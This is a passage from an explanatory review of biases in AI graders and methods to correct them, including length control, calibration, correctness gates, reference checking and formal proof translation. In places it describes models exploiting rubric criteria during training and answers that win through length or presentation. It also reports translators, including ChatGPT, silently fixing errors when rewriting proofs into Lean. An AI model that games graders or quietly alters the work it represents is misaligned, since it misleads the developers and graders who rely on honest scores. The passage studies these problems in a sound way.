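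Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. The die rubric, for example, has two criteria that reward dividing the favorable outcomes by the total. If each criterion is dropped independently half the time, both are dropped only a quarter of the time, and otherwise at least one still rewards the same content. Yang and colleagues therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping each group as a whole. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, depending on subject and model size, though most of these differences also rest on single runs. An existing alternative, which gives more weight to the criteria that best separate the answers, left the medical score 1.2 points below ordinary training. Those criteria may be the ones the model is learning to exploit.

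Dropout slows the decline but doesn't stop it. Even with half the criteria dropped, the science score fell by 16.4 points from its peak by step 600. Training without dropout, stopped at its best point, would have scored 67.5%, well above the late average of any dropout run. Stopping early requires a better grader or a warning sign, like the one Mahmoud and colleagues propose, to show when the peak has passed, so dropout is most useful to a developer who has neither.

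Dropout also doesn't fill gaps in a rubric. If nine tenths of the weight rewards answers just for including content, a random half of the criteria will on average have the same imbalance, and resampling can't add a penalty for false statements if the rubric has none. Yang and colleagues scored every answer against rubrics, so their results don't show whether graders without a rubric would prefer the dropout runs' answers to the original model's.

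## Correcting a score for length and style

Developers who have to keep a biased grader can adjust its scores, change its instructions, or rewrite the answers before grading. Most of these corrections target length and formatting, which a program can measure without understanding the answer.

### Taking length out of a win rate

Suppose a grader prefers model A's answers to model B's 60% of the time. The odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is 0.405. The statistical correction splits this number into two parts:

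$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (q_A - q_B) + \gamma\, d$$

Here $p$ is the chance that A wins, $q_A$ and $q_B$ are the quality of the two models, $d$ is how much longer A's answer is than B's, and $\gamma$ is the effect of length on the verdict. A regression estimates the qualities and $\gamma$ from many comparisons. If A wins more often on questions where its answer is unusually long, the estimate of $\gamma$ is positive.

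Setting the length term to zero then gives an estimate of how often A would win if both answers were equally long. If length contributes 0.30 of the 0.405 log-odds, the remaining 0.105 corresponds to a win rate of about 53%.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied this idea to AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A grader based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. Their regression has three terms:

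$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi_m \tanh\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\text{std}(\Delta)}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,h_x$$

The first term is the difference in quality between model $m$ and the baseline $b$. The second term applies a tanh function to the difference in length, $\Delta$. This function levels off, so extra words matter less once an answer is much longer than the baseline's. The third term allows for the difficulty $h_x$ of each instruction, which affects some models more than others. The corrected win rate leaves out the second term.

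To test the correction, the researchers asked the same models to be as concise or as detailed as possible. The table shows the win rates of three of the six models before and after the correction.

| Model | Concise, raw → corrected | Standard, raw → corrected | Detailed, raw → corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% → 41.9% | 50.0% → 50.0% | 64.3% → 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% → 23.0% | 18.3% → 23.7% | 24.6% → 23.2% |
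| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% → 18.2% | 15.7% → 25.3% | 24.4% → 30.3% |

The correction removed nearly all of the effect for Mixtral and much of it for GPT-4 Turbo, but Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points by being detailed instead of concise. Either the correction was incomplete or the detailed answers were better.

Correcting for length also changed the ranking. An older version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. The correlation between the benchmark's ranking and that of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, increased from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This suggests that the model grader had given length more weight than people do, though the increase could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The higher correlation isn't evidence that the corrected score measures correctness, because Chatbot Arena voters also favor longer answers.

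### Style control in public rankings

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar correction to Chatbot Arena itself. The ranking already used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each competitor a strength and treats the difference between two strengths as the log-odds of winning. LMSYS, the research group that ran the site, added four features to this regression: the length of the answers and their numbers of headers, lists and bold passages. Each feature is a relative difference, such as

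$$\frac{\text{length}_A - \text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A + \text{length}_B}$$

With this formula, the difference between answers of 40 and 20 tokens counts as large, while the difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens counts as tiny. LMSYS then normalized the features to compare their coefficients.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If these coefficients are per standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time against an otherwise equal one. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

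The coefficients depend on what else is in the regression. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so without a length term, the coefficient for lists included part of the effect of length. The coefficient for length can likewise include the effect of anything the regression omits, such as completeness. LMSYS acknowledged this problem, giving the example of a reasoning question where working through the steps makes an answer both longer and better.

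The site, now called Arena, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* describes an extended version of style control that also adjusts for emoji and for how positive or negative an answer sounds. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that the search ranking went back to excluding style control by default in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026, Arena added corrections for two biases it had found in votes cast during ordinary chats. Users favored the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

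Scale AI, which supplies training data and runs its own ranking of language models, corrects for length, formatting and loading time. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), answers won 67% of comparisons when they were 2,000 tokens longer than the competing answer and 20% when they were 2,000 tokens shorter. Users also favored answers that took longer to load, perhaps because they saw the delay as a sign of careful thought.

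Correcting for loading time alone moved the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 from 2nd place to 7th. But Scale AI also found that Claude models did better on difficult prompts when they used extended reasoning. Slower models may therefore score higher partly because their answers are better, and correcting for loading time would remove that part of their advantage too.

### What the regression cannot separate

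The correction can erase a real advantage. Suppose a grader ignores length and counts only the correct points in an answer. Each extra point adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning and takes 60 words to explain. Model A usually makes one more point than model B, though sometimes two and sometimes none, so it wins about 62% of the time.

In these comparisons, length predicts the verdict just as accurately as the number of points does. A regression that includes length but not points would give length a coefficient of 0.5 per 60 words and leave no difference in quality. The corrected win rate would be 50%, even though A's answers are more complete and the grader had no bias.

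If one model's answers are always longer than the other's, say by 200 words, no comparison shows how the two models do at equal length, so the regression can't separate the effect of quality from the effect of length. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval doesn't check whether each model has produced both long and short answers, and suggests asking models for whichever kind is missing. But a model asked for a longer answer may also add useful content, so the correction could still remove credit for real quality.

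The correction also can't distinguish a correct short answer from a wrong one. Suppose that in the round-trip problem, a grader prefers the long, wrong answer (45 km/h) to the short, correct one (40 km/h) 65% of the time. If length contributes 0.30 to the log-odds, the correction lowers that rate to 58%, so the grader still favors the wrong answer. A short answer of 45 km/h would get the same 0.30 adjustment when compared with a long answer of the same length as the one above.

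Dubois and colleagues showed how someone could exploit a simple regression that corrects for length. They kept GPT-4's answers intact only when they were much better than the baseline's and about as long, and cut the rest to a few characters. The uncorrected win rate was 3.7%, as expected when most answers are useless. But because the short answers were also the ones that lost, the regression attributed the losses to length and put the win rate at 25.9%.

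Adding a penalty for large length coefficients reduced this to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate. A simpler correction, which averages a model's win rates on its longer and shorter answers, was even easier to game. The trick raised the corrected win rate by 40.8 points.

### Changing the prompt or grading twice

Soumik tested nine grading methods, including the basic prompt, with the same five models whose preferences for length and markdown the study had measured. The others include asking for step-by-step analysis, supplying a list of criteria, and grading each pair twice with the order swapped, counting a disagreement as a tie. Another method combines all three. The table shows how often each grader agreed with human preferences on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of conversations that people have already judged.

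| Grader | Basic prompt | Order swap | Step-by-step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 65.2% | 69.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 65.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 65.4% | 65.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 65.5% |

Soumik made 20 comparisons with the basic prompt, so about one would pass the usual threshold of p < 0.05 by chance even if nothing worked. The Holm–Bonferroni method corrects for this by comparing the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. The gains of Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash with the combined method remain significant after this correction under both of the study's statistical tests. Claude's gain with step-by-step analysis remains significant under one test (p = 0.0009, against a threshold of 0.0028) but not the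 other (p = 0.004). This is probably why Soumik counts three such gains in some places and two in others.

These gains show that the graders agreed more with people's preferences, not that they judged correctness better or became less biased. The combined method made four of the five graders favor longer answers more than they had with the basic prompt, and no method reliably reduced the length preference across models. Step-by-step analysis did weaken the preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, on a scale where zero means no preference.

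A second test, LLMBar, comes closer to measuring correctness. It pairs a clearly better answer with one that is superficially appealing. On 200 of these pairs, step-by-step analysis raised Claude's accuracy from 74.0% to 87.0%, a gain that remains statistically significant after the correction for multiple tests.

Swapping the order lowered every grader's accuracy, GPT-4o's by 11 points. Since every pair has a clear winner, calling a tie is always an error here. The combined method, which did best on MT-Bench, cut Llama's accuracy from 66.5% to 53.5%. Tuning a grader to agree with people on ordinary answers can therefore make it worse at rejecting answers that only look good.

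### Adjusting the grader's confidence

*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026), from October, introduces a method called CaLLM that compares a grader's confidence with human choices. A grader is calibrated if, among the pairs where it is 80% confident in the first answer, people prefer that answer 80% of the time. CaLLM looks for groups of pairs in which this fails, such as those where the first answer is longer. It defines the bias in a group $g$ as the largest gap in any band of confidence $I$:

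$$\text{bias}_g = \max_I \left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y - f \mid g,\ f \in I\,\right]\right|$$

Here $f$ is the grader's confidence in the first answer, and $Y$ is 1 if a person preferred that answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose the grader is about 80% confident in a group of longer answers, but people choose them only 65% of the time. The method would lower the grader's confidence by 15 points, to about 65%. The verdict changes only if the corrected confidence falls below 50%.

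CaLLM makes such adjustments for many groups at once, a procedure called multicalibration. It can also correct biases that nobody has named, because it searches numerical representations of the text for patterns in the grader's errors. The bias remaining in any group has a proven upper limit, which is low if the representation captures those patterns well. Naming a group explicitly, for example by supplying the difference in length, gives a tighter limit. On five sets of human preferences, CaLLM reduced the bias within groups and predicted people's choices more accurately.

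CaLLM keeps a grader's preference for longer answers to the extent that people share it, unlike a regression that sets the length term to zero. This protects answers that are longer because they are more complete, but it also preserves people's mistakes. If hurried readers choose a well-argued wrong answer 70% of the time, a grader perfectly calibrated to their choices will be 70% confident in it. The same calculation could use correctness labels instead of preference labels, but someone would first have to establish which answers are correct.

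### Rewriting answers into a common style

Another option is to remove the differences in style before grading. Soumik recommends putting answers into the same format when comparing models, but didn't test how well this works.

A program can easily strip markdown from an answer, but even this can change its content. Markdown uses asterisks for italics, so a program that removes them can turn 2\*3\*4 into 234. Removing indentation can break a Python program, and removing a heading such as "Case 2: $x < 0$" can leave a proof without one of its assumptions.

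Having a model rewrite the answers removes more of the differences, including tone and wordiness, but risks more serious errors. The model might drop a condition such as "if $x$ is not zero", or shorten a worked check to "this was verified", which removes evidence the grader could have tested. It might also correct a mistake, for example by changing the result of "average speed = (30 + 60)/2 = 45 km/h" to 40, and the grader would then credit the original model with the correction.

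Models don't always follow such instructions, either, as when some of Soumik's "expanded" answers came out shorter than the originals.

Average accuracy can hide these changes. Suppose 60% of the original answers are right, and the rewriter spoils 2% of the right ones and repairs 5% of the wrong ones. The share of right answers rises only from 60% to 60.8%, but 3.2% of all answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. When answers have a definite result, a program can compare the results before and after rewriting and discard any answer whose result changed. A missing condition or a repaired step in a proof is much harder to detect.

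Rewriting also fails to remove the content that makes a mistake persuasive. The long 45 km/h answer is appealing mostly because of its sanity check and interpretation, and a faithful rewrite would keep both.

### Telling a grader to be strict

If an instruction to be strict makes a grader take a point off every answer, the grader still ranks the answers in the same order. In the invented four-version test, correct terse answers averaged 6.8 points and wrong elaborate ones 5.9, with a standard deviation of 1.5. With a pass mark of 6, the grader would accept 70% of the correct terse answers and 47% of the wrong elaborate ones. If a stricter prompt lowered every score by one point, the grader would accept 45% and 23%, the same as if the pass mark were raised to 7.

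Strictness can also make a grader count errors that it noticed but excused, as Vals AI's tests on student work suggested.

Sapkota and Murshed (2026), in *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading*, compared a strict and a lenient prompt on about 28 exams in undergraduate discrete mathematics. The strict prompt required explicit evidence and complete justification, while the lenient one allowed credit for valid ideas despite imperfect notation or wording. All six models' scores were closer to the human marks with the lenient prompt. Claude Opus 4.7's average error on the total score fell from 16.3 points to 11.1, but the correlation between its scores and the human ones barely changed, from 0.48 to 0.46. This is consistent with the prompt mainly shifting the scores.

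Gemini 3.1 Pro's average error also fell, from 12.7 points to 8.0, but its correlation with the human scores dropped from 0.58 to 0.34. This means it ordered the students less well, though with so few exams the drop could be due to chance. Sapkota and Murshed added the lenient prompt after seeing that the strict one was too harsh on this exam, so its better results here don't show that leniency would help elsewhere.

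*Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues, 2026) tested such instructions on a much larger scale. Models graded the code that 570 students wrote for a 35-point computer vision exam. Two human graders differed by 2.61 points on average. GPT-5.5's marks were off by an average of 2.43 points with a neutral prompt and 4.43 with a strict one. Gemini 3.1 Pro's error rose from 1.86 to 2.75.

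The strict prompt affected models with downloadable weights far more severely. For 14 of the 17, it raised the average error to 8 points or more. Three of them gave almost no marks, averaging between 0 and 0.56 out of 35.

Specific rules in the prompt caused the damage, not its harsh tone. Calling the grader "harsh" without adding any rules changed the error by less than two points in all three models tested. One of the rules was "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly," which contradicts a marking scheme that awards partial credit. That rule alone made two of the three models in this test stop giving marks. In two runs the researchers checked by hand, 20% and 43% of the zeros came with an explanation listing partial credit the student had earned.

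The same strict prompt made ten of the 17 models less accurate and seven more accurate on a second exam, in machine learning, with 1,038 students. Most models had graded this exam too generously, and the prompt tended to improve the accuracy of those that had been most generous.

For GPT-5.4, the right instruction depended on the exam. A lenient prompt cut its average error on the vision exam from 4.69 points to 2.69, because it had been marking too low. On the machine learning exam, the lenient prompt raised its error from 4.30 to 8.30. A developer therefore needs some human marks from each exam to know which way to adjust the prompt.

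Those marks can also serve as training data. Habibullah and colleagues trained five small open models on about 3,900 graded examples from the two exams. The models then agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human grader did, and the harsh prompts changed their average error by no more than 0.32 points.

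## Checking correctness separately from quality

One approach is to check correctness first, with a test that presentation can barely affect, and score the explanation afterwards. Correcting for length and style, by contrast, doesn't change how a grader judges correctness.

### The correctness gate

The first step is to extract the result from the answer, which is easiest when the question asks for it in a fixed place, such as the last line. The second is to mark the result as a pass or a fail by comparing it with a reference answer, repeating the calculation or, when the answer is a program, running it. A grader scores the explanation only after this test, on a separate scale, and no explanation score can turn a fail into a pass. Because the test uses only the extracted result, headings and claims that the work was checked can't influence it.

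In the round-trip example, repeating the short calculation is enough to pass 40 km/h and fail 45 km/h. The other seven points of the invented rubric can still measure the explanation:

| | Short answer, 40 km/h | Long answer, 45 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Pass | Fail |
| Explanation, out of 7 | 1 | 7 |
| Original total, out of 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Rank by original total | Second | First |
| Rank with a gate | First | Second |

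Let $c$ be 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one, and let $q$ be the explanation score, from 0 to 1. A weighted sum and a gate combine them differently:

$$S_{\text{sum}} = w\,c + (1-w)\,q, \qquad S_{\text{gate}} = c\,[\,b + (1-b)\,q\,]$$

Here $w$ is the weight of the result, and $b$ is the score a correct answer gets with no explanation. The invented rubric is a sum with $w = 0.3$. If $w$ exceeds 0.5, a sum also ranks even a correct answer with no explanation above the best-presented wrong one.

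But with a sum, wrong answers still earn points. With $w = 0.6$, a model that is right half the time and whose explanations always score 1 averages 0.70, while a model that is right 70% of the time and whose explanations score 0.4 averages 0.58. A gate with $b = 0.6$ reverses the order, giving them 0.50 and 0.53. In training, when every sampled answer is wrong, a sum still rewards presentation, while a gate gives them all zero.

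The main drawback of a gate is that it gives every wrong answer the same score. Someone who knows to divide 120 by 3 but writes 30 gets the same zero as someone who averaged the speeds. On hard problems, where nearly every answer may fail, a gate has the same weakness as the pass-or-fail verdicts in Ma and colleagues' study of proofs.

One remedy is to also test intermediate results, here the 120 km and the 3 hours, so that partial credit depends on content a grader can check. *SoK* (2026), a paper on grading legal exams, similarly proposes tying every point to a step of the expected solution and judging later steps against the candidate's own earlier decision, so that candidates don't lose points repeatedly for one mistake.

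*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses a rubric that puts hard rules ahead of principles. The grader marks each hard rule as met or unmet, and counts it as unmet if there isn't enough evidence. It scores principles, such as the quality of the reasoning, from 0 to 100. An answer that meets more hard rules always scores higher, so the principles only rank answers that meet the same number of rules. For anything a program can settle, such as word counts, format or arithmetic, the grader must write and run code, and it may cite only output that the code returned.

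This protects correctness only if correctness outranks the other hard rules. Suppose a rubric had one hard rule for the right result, one for a word count and one for a heading. A wrong answer that met the last two would beat a correct answer that met neither.

### Comparing the result with a reference

Errors in the correctness test matter more when the test is a gate, because a correct answer that fails it loses all credit. Matching programs make fewer of these errors on numbers than on other kinds of answers. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested graders on 1,000 questions, each with a reference answer and two answers to judge, one labelled right and one labelled wrong by people. A standard matching program judged 83.6% of numerical answers correctly, 72.0% of algebraic expressions and 8.6% of answers in words. Rejecting every answer would have scored 50%, so the 8.6%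 figure presumably counts cases where the program returned no verdict as errors.

Model graders handled varied wording much better. GPT-4o-mini was right 92.9% of the time overall and Qwen3-32B 95.8%. Without the reference answer, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 78.9%, and all but the smallest of the 12 models in this comparison lost between 5 and 19 percentage points.

The remaining errors often involved correct answers that looked different from the reference, such as an unsimplified formula or a list in another order. GPT-4o judged only 78% of equations correctly. Yan and colleagues also built a harder set of 1,000 answers on which five model graders had disagreed. The best grader judged 72.6% of them correctly, but 709 of the answers were wrong, so marking every answer wrong would have scored 70.9%.

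A developer can check answers with a matching program first and pass only the rejected ones to a model grader. Huang and colleagues found that the answers their matching programs accepted were almost always right, so those don't need a second check. If 60 of 100 answers are right and the program wrongly rejects 14% of those 60, it accepts about 52. The model then grades the other 48 or so, including about 8 right answers.

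A reference answer can also do harm, but it improved grading in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026). The paper measured balanced accuracy, the average of a grader's accuracy on right answers and on wrong ones. On 500 pairs, balanced accuracy was 0.919 when the grader had the reference answer, 0.852 when it had background knowledge instead, and 0.645 when it had neither. Part of the reference's advantage is mechanical, because a right answer repeats it.

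A text can have many acceptable summaries, and giving the grader a reference summary led it to flag more correct sentences as errors. The increase was statistically significant under only one of two scoring methods, but it fits the paper's conclusion that a reference helps when it is the only acceptable answer and hurts when it is one of many.

### When the list of references is incomplete

A correct answer to an open-ended factual question can be worded in many ways, and a list of reference answers may omit some of them or go out of date. In a pilot reported in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026), exact matching rejected all 26 wrong answers but also 48 of 115 correct ones. Model graders that had only the references made mistakes where the list had gaps. The paper also cites Chalamalasetti and Vajjala (2026), who found that graders without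 references tend to err in the opposite direction, giving wrong answers too much credit.

Feng, Zhang and Chen propose a grader, FactForm, that marks an answer correct if it matches the references and otherwise checks it against a short note of facts. A model writes this note by searching Wikipedia and condensing the results. It bases the searches on the question alone, so a persuasive wrong answer can't steer them towards passages that seem to support it.

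The grader then fills in a form in a fixed order, and a program converts the entries into a score. An answer that matches the reference scores 1. Otherwise, it scores 1 if the note supports it, 0 if the note contradicts it, and can score in between if the note doesn't settle the question. A false statement about what the question asked cuts the score to a quarter. The form determines 90% of the final score, and the rest comes from the model's estimate of how likely a careful fact-checker would be to accept the answer.

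The researchers tested FactForm on 998 new answers, and people checked 400 of them against the facts. The researchers estimated that about 30% of the answers the dataset's reference-based labels marked as wrong were right.

| Grader | Average credit given to wrong answers | Average credit withheld from right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 1.0% | 82.1% |
| BEM, a small model trained to compare answers | 39.5% | 15.3% |
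| Model grader with references, two verdicts | 2.7% | 19.8% |
| Model grader with references, five-point scale | 7.1% | 16.1% |
| FactForm | 7.3% | 8.2% |

FactForm's gain comes entirely from right answers. It gives wrong answers more credit than the simpler two-verdict grader does, so the two-verdict grader may be better for screening answers when accepting a wrong one is worse than rejecting a right one. The two-verdict grader was also more accurate on answers marked as right in the references.

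FactForm costs about 0.34 cents per answer, compared with 0.08 cents for a model grader with references. Its advantage depends on the model that fills in the form. When GPT-6.1 Terra filled it in, FactForm's average error was no lower than that of the graders with references. A loosely worded note can also support a wrong answer. The evidence covers only short factual answers in English.

### When there is no reference

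Some answers can be tested even when nobody knows the correct one in advance. A grader can check a proposed speed against the length of the trip, and a developer can run a program on test cases. These tests can be too weak, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment.

Otherwise a model has to judge the answer, and its ratings of single answers are a poor basis for a pass/fail check. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 model graders on answers to 5,000 prompts. Their ratings changed from run to run and clustered near the top of the scale, because most answers seem good when rated alone.

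Comparing answers with each other works better. Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, had models write up to 16 solutions to a programming or mathematics problem and then pick the best one. In each comparison, the model rated two solutions from 1 to 10, and a wide gap counted for more than a narrow one:

$$\mu_i = \frac{\sum_j w_{ij}\,v_{ij}}{\sum_j w_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \max\left(\frac{|r_i - r_j|}{9},\ \tau\right)$$

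Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings, $v_{ij}$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and $\tau$ is a small minimum weight. A solution that wins one comparison by 9 to 3 and loses another by 5 to 6 scores 0.86, whereas counting wins alone would give it 0.5. To save effort, the method mostly pairs solutions with similar scores, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. It raised the share of problems solved by up to 10% compared with rating each solution on its own.

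A comparison can only show which solution is better, though. If all 16 are wrong, one still wins the tournament without passing any test of correctness.

### Requiring quotations

Code can rarely settle whether an explanation meets a rubric's criteria, so a grader has to judge, and it may credit content that isn't there. Evidence-bound grading requires the grader to quote the passage that meets each criterion. In the version that Wang and colleagues used for their held-out tests, the grader copies the supporting words exactly and cites their line number, and a script checks that the words occur on that line. The instructions deny credit for claiming to meet a criterion, repeating its keywords, or describing plans that the answer never carries out.

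A passage quoted accurately from an answer can still be false. For example, "The average speed is 45 km/h" appears word for word in the long answer and would satisfy a criterion that the answer state an average speed. The script checks that the passage exists, but the grader has to judge whether it is true. The grader is even instructed not to treat ordinary mistakes or hallucinations as attempts to game the score, because the aim was to catch claims made in place of content.

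Quotations can also be misleading when the grader cuts them short. For example, the grader could quote only "taking the mean gives 45 km/h" from an answer that reads "taking the mean gives 45 km/h, which is wrong". The grader can also avoid quoting anything by marking a criterion as a property of the whole response.

The mechanical check itself seems to contribute little. It caused only a small part of the fall in scores when Wang and colleagues regraded suspicious responses. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, found a similarly small effect with a system called RULERS. The system turns a rubric into a fixed checklist, requires evidence that a program can verify, and uses 200 human-scored examples to convert the results to the human scale.

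With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, RULERS reached a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores on student essays, compared with 0.46 for a single overall score. Removing the evidence requirement lowered kappa only to 0.68 on the essays and by 0.02 to 0.05 on three other datasets. Most of these drops are within the margin of error. The human scores measured the quality of texts such as essays and summaries, so the experiment doesn't show how much quotations help a grader catch false statements.

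The design in *SoK* treats a quotation that fails the check as a system error and never as a deduction, because a student shouldn't lose a point when the grader misquotes a correct passage. The design also uses code to add up the points.

### Panels of graders

Requiring several graders to agree reduces the errors that only one of them makes. Grayzel (2026), in *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, tested this on IMO-GradingBench, a set of 1,000 proofs of olympiad problems marked by human experts. Three inexpensive models graded each proof using a reference solution, and a mark of at least 6 out of 7 counted as a pass.

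Precision is the share of proofs accepted by the grader that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of proofs the experts passed that the grader also accepted. The last column gives the false positive rate, calculated from the published figures.

| Grader or rule | Precision | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.640 | 0.953 | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.716 | 0.889 | 18% |
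| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.815 | 0.812 | 10% |
| Majority of the three | 0.744 | 0.912 | 16% |
| All three agree | 0.855 | 0.777 | 7% |

Requiring all three graders to agree gave the highest precision but rejected 22% of the proofs that deserved to pass. Majority vote had the highest recall of the voting rules, though Gemma alone accepted more of the good proofs. Neither rule clearly beat DeepSeek alone in overall agreement with the experts, so the choice of rule mainly determines which kind of error is more common.

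The panel cost just under a cent per proof, compared with 16 cents for Claude Opus 4.7. On a sample of 200 proofs, the panel's majority vote agreed with the experts exactly as often as Claude did. Grayzel found that the more expensive models were still better at ranking proofs by quality. The graders could choose only among 0, 1, 6 and 7 points, which leaves out most partial credit.

Experts had failed about one in seven of the proofs that all three graders passed. If the graders made their errors independently, all three would accept only about 0.5% of the proofs that the experts failed (28% × 18% × 10%). They actually accepted 7%, which is 14 times as many. Some of these proofs may be borderline, but the graders evidently tend to miss the same flaws.

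*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found the same overlap between different types of grader. It examined 84 cases in which a decision model, an alternative to a language model for applying rubrics, was confident but disagreed with the human label. The median verdict of three language models matched the decision model's in 73 of them. A few of the human labels may be mistaken, but a panel still offers little protection against a presentation effect that all its members share.

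### Splitting a proof into separate steps

A proof has no final result to extract, so a correctness gate has to test the argument. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) made this easier by having a model rewrite each proof as a set of modules. Each module states, in ordinary language, its premises, its conclusion and the proof that connects them. A model then checks the modules one at a time, assuming the conclusions of any others that each one relies on. Another model call reviews the reported errors and decides which are serious enough to count.

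The short proof about average speeds would need two modules. One derives $4ab \le (a+b)^2$ from $(a-b)^2 \ge 0$. The other divides that inequality by $2(a+b)$, so its premises must state that both speeds are positive. The proof by two examples would contain a module whose premises cover two pairs of speeds and whose conclusion covers all of them. A grader given only that module would not see the correct arithmetic in the examples, which could distract it from the gap.

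In one olympiad proof, an early lemma establishes that a set can't contain both $d$ and $-d$. A later step uses the lemma as if it proved that all nonzero members of the set have the same sign, but the set $\{1, -2\}$ satisfies only the first claim. The mismatch is easier to notice when the later step has to restate what it relies on.

The researchers ran the whole procedure up to eight times and rejected a proof if any run found an error. On 200 competition proofs by AI models, the procedure found about 90% of the faulty steps. Ordinary grading repeated as many times found roughly the same share but raised more false alarms. The procedure's advantage was greater on 100 research papers containing 109 errors that their authors had later corrected, where it also found clearly more of the errors. It probably helps most on long papers, because the modules stay short as the proof grows.

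The rewriting can introduce errors or remove them. A model that writes out a vague step in full may supply the missing argument, and the grader then approves a better proof than the one submitted. Barkallah and colleagues therefore added an optional loop in which a model compares the two versions and corrects differences. The loop reduces the problem, but it still relies on a model to detect the changes introduced by the rewriting.

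### Formal proof checkers

When a proof is written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a program checks every step instead of a language model, so tone and layout have no effect. Someone still has to translate the written mathematics into Lean, and the translation may state a different theorem or use a different argument from the original.

*The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three translations of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. The faithful one says that some point $x$ has a value at least as large as the value at every other point $y$. Swapping the quantifiers gives the claim that for every $y$ there is some $x$ with a value at least as large, which is trivially true of any function because $x$ can be $y$ itself. The third omits the requirement that the set be nonempty, which makes it false. According to the paper, current translation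 systems accept all three as valid output. Attempting a proof would expose the false version but not the trivial one, which is easy to prove.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a flawed proof that $x^3 - x^2 - x + 1$ is never negative when $x \ge -1$. The proof factors the expression as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$, which is −1 at $x = 0$, where the original expression is 1. The correct factorization is $(x-1)^2(x+1)$. When asked to write the argument in Lean, ChatGPT used the correct factors without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. The theorem is true and the Lean proof is valid, but a grader that relied on Lean's acceptance would have given full marks to a wrong solution.

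The same paper compares OpenAI's written proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow with its Lean version. In one lemma, the written proof bounds a quantity using four additional derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem needs five, because it follows a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof settles the theorem but leaves the written argument unchecked. They don't claim that the written lemma is wrong.

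They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve. That result covers every possible text, so it doesn't show that ordinary proofs are hard to translate.

Translating students' work into Lean can hide mistakes, because translation is least reliable on the incorrect steps, which a grader most needs to catch. In *LeanSide* (2026), experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) but 22 of 117 incorrect ones (19%). In 12 cases, a student had made a small slip, such as omitting a transpose so that the dimensions of two matrices no longer matched. The faulty statement didn't compile, so the translator kept revising it until it did. This repaired the error, despite instructions to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong.

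*FaithSieve* (2026) adds a separate test of whether each Lean statement is faithful to the written step. A model scores whether the objects, the direction of the implication, and the roles of assumptions and conclusions match. The statement counts as faithful only if the total score and every critical score exceed a threshold. This again relies on a model's judgment, but the question is much narrower than whether a whole proof is right.

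### Evidence for simpler graders

More elaborate grading is not always better. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organization RAND, compared five ways of prompting a model grader. The simplest put the whole rubric in one prompt and asked for a score. The other four had a model rewrite the rubric, graded a list of items, split the criteria into smaller ones, or used software to search for a better prompt. The report compared the model's grades with expert grades on student essays, two sets of biology tasks, and answers to harmful requests.

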